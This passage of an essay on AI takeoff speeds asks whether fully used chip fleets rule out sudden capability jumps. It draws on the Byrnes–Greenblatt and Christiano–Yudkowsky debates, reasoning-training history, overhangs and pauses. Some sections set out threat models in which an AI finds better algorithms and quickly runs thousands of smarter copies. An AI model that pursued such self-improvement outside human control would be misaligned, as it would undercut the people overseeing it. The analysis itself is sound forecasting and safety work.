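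Large increases in compute also improved results less than their size might suggest. In OpenAI's published results, a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised o1's score on AIME from about 33% to 66%. Ord calculates that ten times as much reinforcement learning improves results about as much as letting the model think three times as long. Epoch AI's reply, *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, objects that this rule is based on little data and that labs have probably made reinforcement learning much more efficient since o3. xAI's sixfold gain supports that objection. Even if Ord is too pessimistic, labs had to increase reinforcement learning compute many times over to get from o1 to the models of late 2025, in steps that each took months.

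### What caused the delay

Rough arithmetic suggests that the need for chips for the final runs caused little of it. Ord estimates that pretraining a model in this period took around 10^25 FLOP. If o3's reasoning training used a tenth of that, it took 10^24 FLOP, or about 116,000 H100-days at an MFU of 10%. A tenth of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2024 could have done that in three days, or a run as large as pretraining in 29 days.

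Experiments need much more compute than final training runs, which made up about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024. If the same was true of reasoning, developing o3 took ten times the compute of its final run, or 29 days on a tenth of the fleet. A reasoning model trained at the scale of pretraining would have needed 290 days on the same share. The lab could have cut that to about 73 days by assigning 40% of its chips, but it would have had to give up many other experiments.

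| Stage | Time it took | Probable share of the delay due to chips |
|---|---|---|
| First serious work to o1-preview | About three years | Small, since early runs needed few chips |
| o1-preview to o3 | Seven months | About a month |
| o3 to the scale of pretraining | Three months at xAI, longer at most other labs | Possibly half or more, mainly for experiments |

The estimates in the last column are guesses, but other evidence supports the same conclusion for o3. Its most visible advance over o1-preview was that it could use tools, such as a web browser, while reasoning. McGrew says OpenAI already wanted this when it was training o1, but it was hard to implement and took six months. More chips would not have helped much with that. They also can't shorten a model's longest attempts much, because the model writes them one token at a time. In each cycle of DeepSeek's training, which took about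 18 minutes, R1-Zero wrote 8,192 attempts and the system then updated it 16 times.

Training environments were probably the next constraint. Epoch AI cites an estimate that labs could increase the compute for this kind of training tenfold every four months, and suggests that they couldn't go faster partly because environments take time to build. Cursor lists more complex environments among the main improvements in Composer 2.5.

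Release dates are a poor measure of these delays. OpenAI had announced o3 by January 2025, so a version of it existed months before the public could use it, and some of the remaining time went into safety tests and further changes. The causes of the delays also overlap. Labs can use compute to generate and check new problems, so a shortage of problems is partly a shortage of chips. Labs also use compute for the experiments that teach them how to train reasoning models. If a team needed 200 test runs to find out which problems and settings work, twice as many chips might have halved the wait, but a team that already knew would not have needed those runs or the chips for them. OpenAI has not published how many test runs came before o3, so the one month for chips in the table could easily be two or three.

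## Does full use of hardware rule out a sudden jump?

Labs scaled up reasoning training in steps that took months each, while their chips were already full. It would be easy to conclude that full fleets make every new method arrive gradually. The argument goes as follows:

1. Frontier labs' chips are all in use.
2. A new method needs a large share of them to produce a much stronger system.
3. Moving that share is slow or costly.
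4. Therefore the gain arrives gradually.

Even if all of a lab's hardware is in use and moving chips to a new method is slow, a sudden jump is still possible. The slow move delays the gain, but the lab could wait a year for chips and then get them all at once. For the gain to be gradual, the lab also has to produce a series of weaker systems along the way.

Frontier labs' chips are mostly in use, apart from new deliveries, quiet hours and occasional pauses. But the five largest labs probably have less than half of the world's AI compute, and that total excludes the gaming PCs in people's homes. Compute outside these labs matters a great deal if a method needs only ten chips, but hardly at all if it needs a million.

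### A method that fits on a gaming PC

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain for clues about future AI, thinks ten chips would be plenty for superintelligence, which he defines roughly as figuring things out much better and faster than people in essentially all fields. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he predicts that language models will never reach that level. He expects a different kind of AI, which learns more like the brain does, to reach it with very little compute.

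Byrnes's main evidence is the human cortex, which he considers a fairly uniform learning algorithm. The design of the whole brain has to fit into a small genome, and people invented farming, computers and rockets without any change to that design. He concludes that a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" exists and that nobody has found it yet.

Byrnes had estimated the compute needed two years earlier, in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). He estimated that 10^13 to 10^14 signals cross the brain's synapses each second. If a chip needs about one calculation per signal, it could match the brain with 10^14 calculations a second, about a tenth of an H100's peak speed. Byrnes thinks even this is too high, because programmers would write the brain's algorithm directly for the chip instead of simulating neurons. He compares this to multiplying two numbers on a laptop, which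 is far quicker than having the laptop simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator. He gave a 75% chance that a single gaming PC from January 2023, with an Nvidia RTX 4090, could run a human-level AI at human speed.

That estimate is for an algorithm that people, or the AI itself, have already spent a few years making more efficient, so we can infer little from it about the first version. In 2025, however, Byrnes guessed that one gaming GPU would also be enough to train such an AI from scratch, with a thousandth of the compute that language models used in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so this would be about 2 × 10^22. He expects researchers to use about ten H100s in practice and to finish a training run in perhaps a couple of weeks.

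Byrnes also thinks that once the new kind of AI does anything that looks impressive, only 0 to 30 person-years of research will separate it from superintelligence, whereas *AI 2027* puts the same gap at millions of person-years. He expects the gap to last at most two years, and possibly no time at all if a single training run passes both thresholds. He compares this to AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, but getting it far beyond that takes little more.

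Having every chip already in use would not slow this scenario at all. The table includes other estimates of the compute needed, which would give a very different answer. A commenter on Byrnes's post estimated that a human brain does very roughly 3 × 10^23 calculations in a lifetime. That much compute cost about $200,000 in 2025. The last row assumes a thousand times as much compute. The 2,000 chips are the spare ones at the hypothetical lab with 100,000 chips.

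| Size of training run | FLOP | H100-days at 35% MFU | Time on 2,000 spare chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's guess | 2 × 10^22 | 670 | 8 hours |
| One human lifetime | 3 × 10^23 | 10,000 | 5 days |
| A thousand human lifetimes | 3 × 10^26 | 10 million | 14 years |

Even if a new algorithm used GPUs only a tenth as efficiently, Byrnes's run would take just over three days on the spare chips.

### How inefficient the first version would be

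Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, wrote the longest reply to Byrnes's post. He expects a slower takeoff (the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it). He argues that before anyone has the complete method, people will have a worse version that needs far more compute. His example is an early version that needs a thousand times the compute of a human lifetime to match top experts (the last row of the table). He expects that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU, somebody will use a much bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research.

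If Greenblatt is right, the first useful version of the method needs about as much compute as a flagship model, so whoever discovers it needs a large share of a frontier lab's compute. How long this remains true depends on how quickly researchers make the method more efficient. For language models, Byrnes's later post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes three estimates, ranging from a halving of the required compute every eight months to a fourfold improvement each year. At those rates, a thousandfold improvement would take five to seven years. AI systems that do research could shorten this considerably.

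Byrnes doesn't think these rates apply to his scenario. In a note he added to *Foom & Doom 1* in July 2026, he says it is somewhat misleading to describe language models as the product of a long series of improvements. To the extent the description is true, he attributes it to language models' reliance on data and compute, which a brain-like AI would not share. He also says a slow takeoff requires some obstacle that keeps the method from reaching superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work, even though it can already do impressive things, and he can't think of one. Greenblatt answers that the obstacle is the inefficiency of the first version.

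They also disagree about whether researchers could combine the new method with language models. Greenblatt thinks almost any method can learn partly by imitation, so labs would train an early brain-like system on a huge amount of human text and get useful results sooner. Progress would then look more like a continuation of the existing trend. Byrnes replies that people don't learn this way. If Bob says something Alice doesn't understand, she asks what he means, and a module in her brain that made her repeat it would only get in the way. Greenblatt responds that engineers only need to find some way to use imitation data, whether or not the brain's algorithm does.

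Reasoning training fits Greenblatt's expectation because labs added it to models they had already trained on text. But Byrnes has in mind a different kind of AI from a language model trained with reinforcement learning, so reasoning training isn't strong evidence against him.

Byrnes compares existing language models to the Go programs before AlphaGo, which played decently but were far surpassed by a new method. Greenblatt points out that this analogy implies a different future from the one Byrnes describes. By that analogy, language models would already do a substantial part of human work, and the new method would take a year or two and vast computing resources to overtake people. AlphaGo came from DeepMind, which had access to Google's chips.

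On the narrow question of compute, Greenblatt seems to have the better argument. First versions of software are usually inefficient, and a lab with a million chips would not wait for an efficient version if an inefficient one already worked. But somebody with that many chips has to notice the early version. Byrnes objected in 2023 that people run far more experiments on small clusters than on large ones. A university group or startup that found a promising algorithm might improve it on the machines it had instead of adapting it to the world's largest cluster.

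Greenblatt gives about a 3% chance that a small team with fewer than 32 H100-equivalents goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any better-resourced group has built powerful AI. He gives about a 10% chance of a less extreme surprise, in which a sudden advance worth at least two years of normal AI progress comes before AI can fully automate AI research. He equates two years of progress with perhaps a 400-fold increase in effective compute, which is far larger than the tenfold gain from the invented method.

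### Whether weaker versions give warning

The idea that weaker versions come first goes back to Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. His 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds" argued for a gradual takeoff and predicted that world output would double over four years before it first doubled in a single year. Yudkowsky, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote a running response to the essay on September 14, 2021, and then argued with Christiano about it. MIRI published the transcript that November (MIRI, 2021).

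Christiano's main claim in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) is that earlier systems could do nearly as well at whatever a world-changing system can do. He argues that if a system could improve itself explosively in a day, another system years earlier could have done so in a month and would already have changed the world. Yudkowsky denies that predecessors need to have a proportionate effect, though he doesn't dispute that they always exist. He asks where the cryptocurrency was that, a year before Bitcoin, had 95% of its ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions.

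In a later discussion with Christiano and Yudkowsky, Ajeya Cotra, who also forecasts AI progress, used aircraft to illustrate Christiano's view. The Wright brothers' first flight was a sudden jump in how high a machine could fly, which almost nobody was trying to improve. It had little immediate effect on the cost of travel per mile, which many people were trying to lower. Christiano expects smooth progress on measures that many people are trying to improve, and he thinks the equivalent of the first flight has already happened for transformative AI.

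Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, questioned the relevance of aircraft and steamships in the same discussion. He argued that an algorithm that does human-level science without much compute is either within reach or not, whatever the history of other technologies. Carl Shulman, who had described the software-limited scenario with Sandberg in 2010, answered that throughout that history, including in computer science, one idea has rarely produced a huge gain when thousands or millions of people were working on a problem. He said a secret algorithm with no weaker predecessors would be a "separate, additional miracle" that has to occur just as AI is already accelerating its own development.

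Shulman's reply is a good reason to think Byrnes's scenario is unlikely, but it applies best to well-explored areas. Language models are one such area, since several rich labs compete to get more out of each chip. Few people work on brain-like algorithms, and Byrnes expects these algorithms to remain obscure until shortly before they become dangerous.

One commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* argued that the brain must consist of many separate innovations, perhaps 20, each useful on its own, because evolution only keeps changes that are useful at the time. AI researchers would then get a somewhat better system from each innovation they rediscovered. Another commenter compared the brain to a steam engine. Engineers developed the engine through a series of cruder machines that all worked, but someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place.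 People who work out the brain's algorithm by studying brains are also copying a finished machine, so they might skip the weaker versions that evolution had to go through.

### From too few chips to a flood

If a method does need a large share of the fleet, Yudkowsky's account of why early versions may not matter also describes how a lab might come to reassign its chips. The slightly worse AI exists, but it doesn't provide the exciting result that leads to a "boardroom decision to go all in" and spend $100 million on scaling it up. He also imagines a group that gets excited and gives its system ten times as much GPU time, and elsewhere he considers a hundredfold increase.

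In 2021, a decision to spend $100 million on compute might well have needed board approval. At $2 per chip-hour, that buys about 2 million chip-days, which a tenth of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 could supply in 12 days. The lab's heads of research can now presumably approve that much compute on their own.

The cost of moving chips can therefore make progress more sudden, which is the opposite of what the argument for gradual progress predicts. While the evidence for a new method is weak, a lab that is already using all its chips gives the method too few. Once the evidence is strong, managers have reason to move many chips to it quickly, especially if the expected gain is very large.

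Suppose the invented lab lets a team use 1,000 of its 100,000 chips, and the team's result convinces managers to give it 40,000. If both runs last equally long, the second uses 40 times as much compute. If the lab had instead doubled the team's chips every two months, it would have needed almost 11 months to reach 40,000. In that time, it could have trained and studied several systems of intermediate strength.

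How much stronger the second system would be depends on the returns to compute, which Greenblatt measures in standard deviations of human ability. From AlphaZero's results in Go, he estimates a gain of 2 to 4 standard deviations for every tenfold increase in compute. For AI in general, he expects about 1.2 at the point when systems match top humans. A fortyfold increase is 1.6 factors of ten, so it brings

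1.6 × 1.2 ≈ 1.9 standard deviations, or 1.6 × 4 ≈ 6.4 at most.

By his figures, a gain of 1.9 standard deviations would take a program from the level of roughly the thousandth-best Go player to somewhat above the best. That would be a striking advance, but people could probably still recognize the system as a better version of the previous one. A gain of 6.4 standard deviations would take a program from the level of a skilled human, 2 standard deviations above the median player, to well beyond any human, and the lab would have skipped nearly the whole human range. Nobody knows whether a new method would produce gains like those in Go, where a program can generate unlimited practice for itself.

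Waiting to move compute to a new method can also make the eventual move larger. If a fleet quadruples each year, a method that gets its 40% share a year late gets four times as many chips. During that year, engineers can tune the code and build training tasks, so the lab may be able to use all those chips right away.

In reply to Yudkowsky, Christiano argues that people will already be spending heavily on anything that matters. He agrees that progress can be fast in areas that previously received little money, and he thinks AlphaGo was an example, because work on Go programs moved from individual programmers to a large lab. He expects that by the time AI is transformative, investment will be enormous and companies will be bidding up the price of inputs "crazily". He says his view would become more like Yudkowsky's if research spending jumped from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

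His prediction about investment has held up well. Greenblatt counts the investment up to 2025 as evidence for a slower takeoff, though only enough to double its odds relative to the basement scenario. GPU rental prices also rose in 2026 as labs competed for chips. But smooth growth in total spending doesn't guarantee smooth growth for each method. The invented lab's fortyfold increase happened while its fleet stayed the same size, so outsiders who watched only its compute bill would have missed it. Similarly, Yudkowsky says somebody could spend $1 billion on compute for the crucial approach before anyone else had spent $100 million on it, even in an industry that spends far more on AI overall.

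Labs tend to test a method at increasing sizes, as they did with reasoning training, which makes sudden jumps less likely. But a lab in a hurry could skip a step, and if a company keeps its tests secret, outsiders get less warning than the company does.

### The chips that training leaves behind

A lab can also make a sudden jump in how many copies of a system it runs, and full use of its hardware does less to prevent that than to prevent a jump in how strong one system is. On the website If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his co-author and MIRI's president, point out that when training ends, the hardware becomes free to run many copies.

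The usual arithmetic for language models gives an estimate of how many copies of a model its training chips could run. Training takes about six calculations per parameter for each token, and generating a token takes about two per parameter. Chips that trained a model on 20 trillion tokens in 100 days could therefore generate 60 trillion in another 100 days, or about 7 million a second, if they ran as efficiently. At less than half the efficiency, which is more realistic for inference, they could generate about 3 million a second. If each copy writes 50 tokens a second, that is about 60,000 copies.

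Switching chips from training a model to running it is among the easiest moves a lab can make once training ends. No half-finished run has to stop, and the chips suit the job. If the model learned by reinforcement learning, the software also exists already, because many copies of the model were generating attempts throughout training. The lab does have to postpone its next planned use of those chips. It can also run the new model on the chips that served the old one. If the new model is stronger and the same size, customers lose nothing in the switch.

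For a brain-like AI, the number of copies is far less certain. At peak speed, OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 could do about 1.7 × 10^21 calculations a second. If one human-level AI needs 10^14, as Byrnes estimated, the fleet could run 17 million copies. In 2023, he compared his estimate with the median forecast on the prediction website Metaculus, which was 3 × 10^17 for an AI five years after its first demonstration. At that figure, the fleet could run only about 5,700 copies. Even 5,700 copies would be a large research staff if they could do useful research without waiting for chips to run their experiments.

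Full use of hardware would prevent a sudden jump only at a lab whose best AI needs all the lab's chips to run, because that lab has to make its AI more efficient before it can run more copies.

### Busy hardware as a safeguard

In "Planning for AGI and beyond" (2023), Sam Altman made a prominent argument for advancing AI quickly to keep hardware in use. He wrote that reaching human-level AI sooner would probably make the takeoff slower, because a smaller compute overhang would have built up by then.

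Yudkowsky and Soares object that intelligence probably has thresholds. The step from chimpanzees to humans was gradual from one generation to the next, but too fast for other animals to adapt. An AI that runs on a large part of the world's computers might be just smart enough to find new algorithms and chip designs, which could soon lead to a thousand smarter AIs that think thousands of times faster than people. They see plenty of room for such improvements, because a modern data center uses as much electricity as a small city, while a person uses about as much as a large light bulb.

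New chip designs would be slow to help because factories need years to turn them into working hardware, but new algorithms would run on existing chips right away. A fleet fully used by one AI could then run many, so full use doesn't rule out a sudden jump. How likely a jump is depends on how much the algorithms can improve in a short time. The brain's efficiency shows only that a large improvement is physically possible.

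They also doubt that exposing society to ever smarter AIs as fast as possible would teach engineers what they need to know to make AI safe. Soares has argued that alignment research has to proceed in steps that build on each other, so time matters more than the number of systems people can study.

They also accuse Altman of using the argument as an excuse, since he later rushed to build far more computing hardware. That buildout reveals a weakness in the argument, though it doesn't show that the argument was wrong. Using chips for profitable work earns money and attracts investment to buy more of them. OpenAI's fleet grew about 17-fold from the end of 2023, the year of Altman's essay, to the end of 2025. Someone at the company who discovered a new method could therefore divert much more hardware to it in 2026 than in 2023, even though the fleet was fully used in both years.

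### Whether a pause builds up an overhang

The same reasoning comes up in debates about pausing AI. If labs stop training larger models while chips keep improving, the first run after the pause can be much larger than the last one before it. Similarly, Christiano told Yudkowsky he thought a hard takeoff would be very likely if people refused or were unable to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to what it could do, and then one day started using it.

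A commenter on the AI Impacts blog gave a reason to worry more about a hardware overhang in AI than in other technologies. Most technologies can't build one up because research on the technology itself limits them. AI may instead be limited by compute, which will keep getting cheaper whether or not labs pause frontier development.

Cheaper chips do not necessarily lead labs to own more of them, however, because labs order hardware they expect to use, and some would presumably order less during a long pause. Suppose a lab's fleet would normally grow sixteenfold in two years, but a pause on large training runs reduces this to fourfold. When the pause ends, the lab can make its first new run four times as large as its last one. That step is sudden, but the lab has only a quarter of the compute it would have had by then without the pause.

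Research on small models might continue during the pause and make the jump afterward larger. If it makes training three times as efficient each year, the first run after the pause can be worth 36 times as much as the last one before it. Without the pause, the increase would have been 144-fold, spread over two years. The pause therefore makes the increase smaller but more sudden, which people who want time for safety research may prefer.

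The lab also doesn't have to use all its compute the moment a pause ends. A government or a group of labs could avoid most of the jump by letting runs grow in stages, with tests after each stage. Everyone would have to resist the temptation to go first, which gets stronger as the fleets grow.

Byrnes considers most of this dispute irrelevant. If a gaming PC is enough, the overhang has existed for years, and delaying the largest training runs would hardly add to it. He would like human-level AI to arrive later, but worries that campaigns against language models help researchers who present their work on a replacement as the safer option. He thinks a deliberate slowdown in his scenario would probably require one group with a long lead and well-kept secrets, and would gain months at best.
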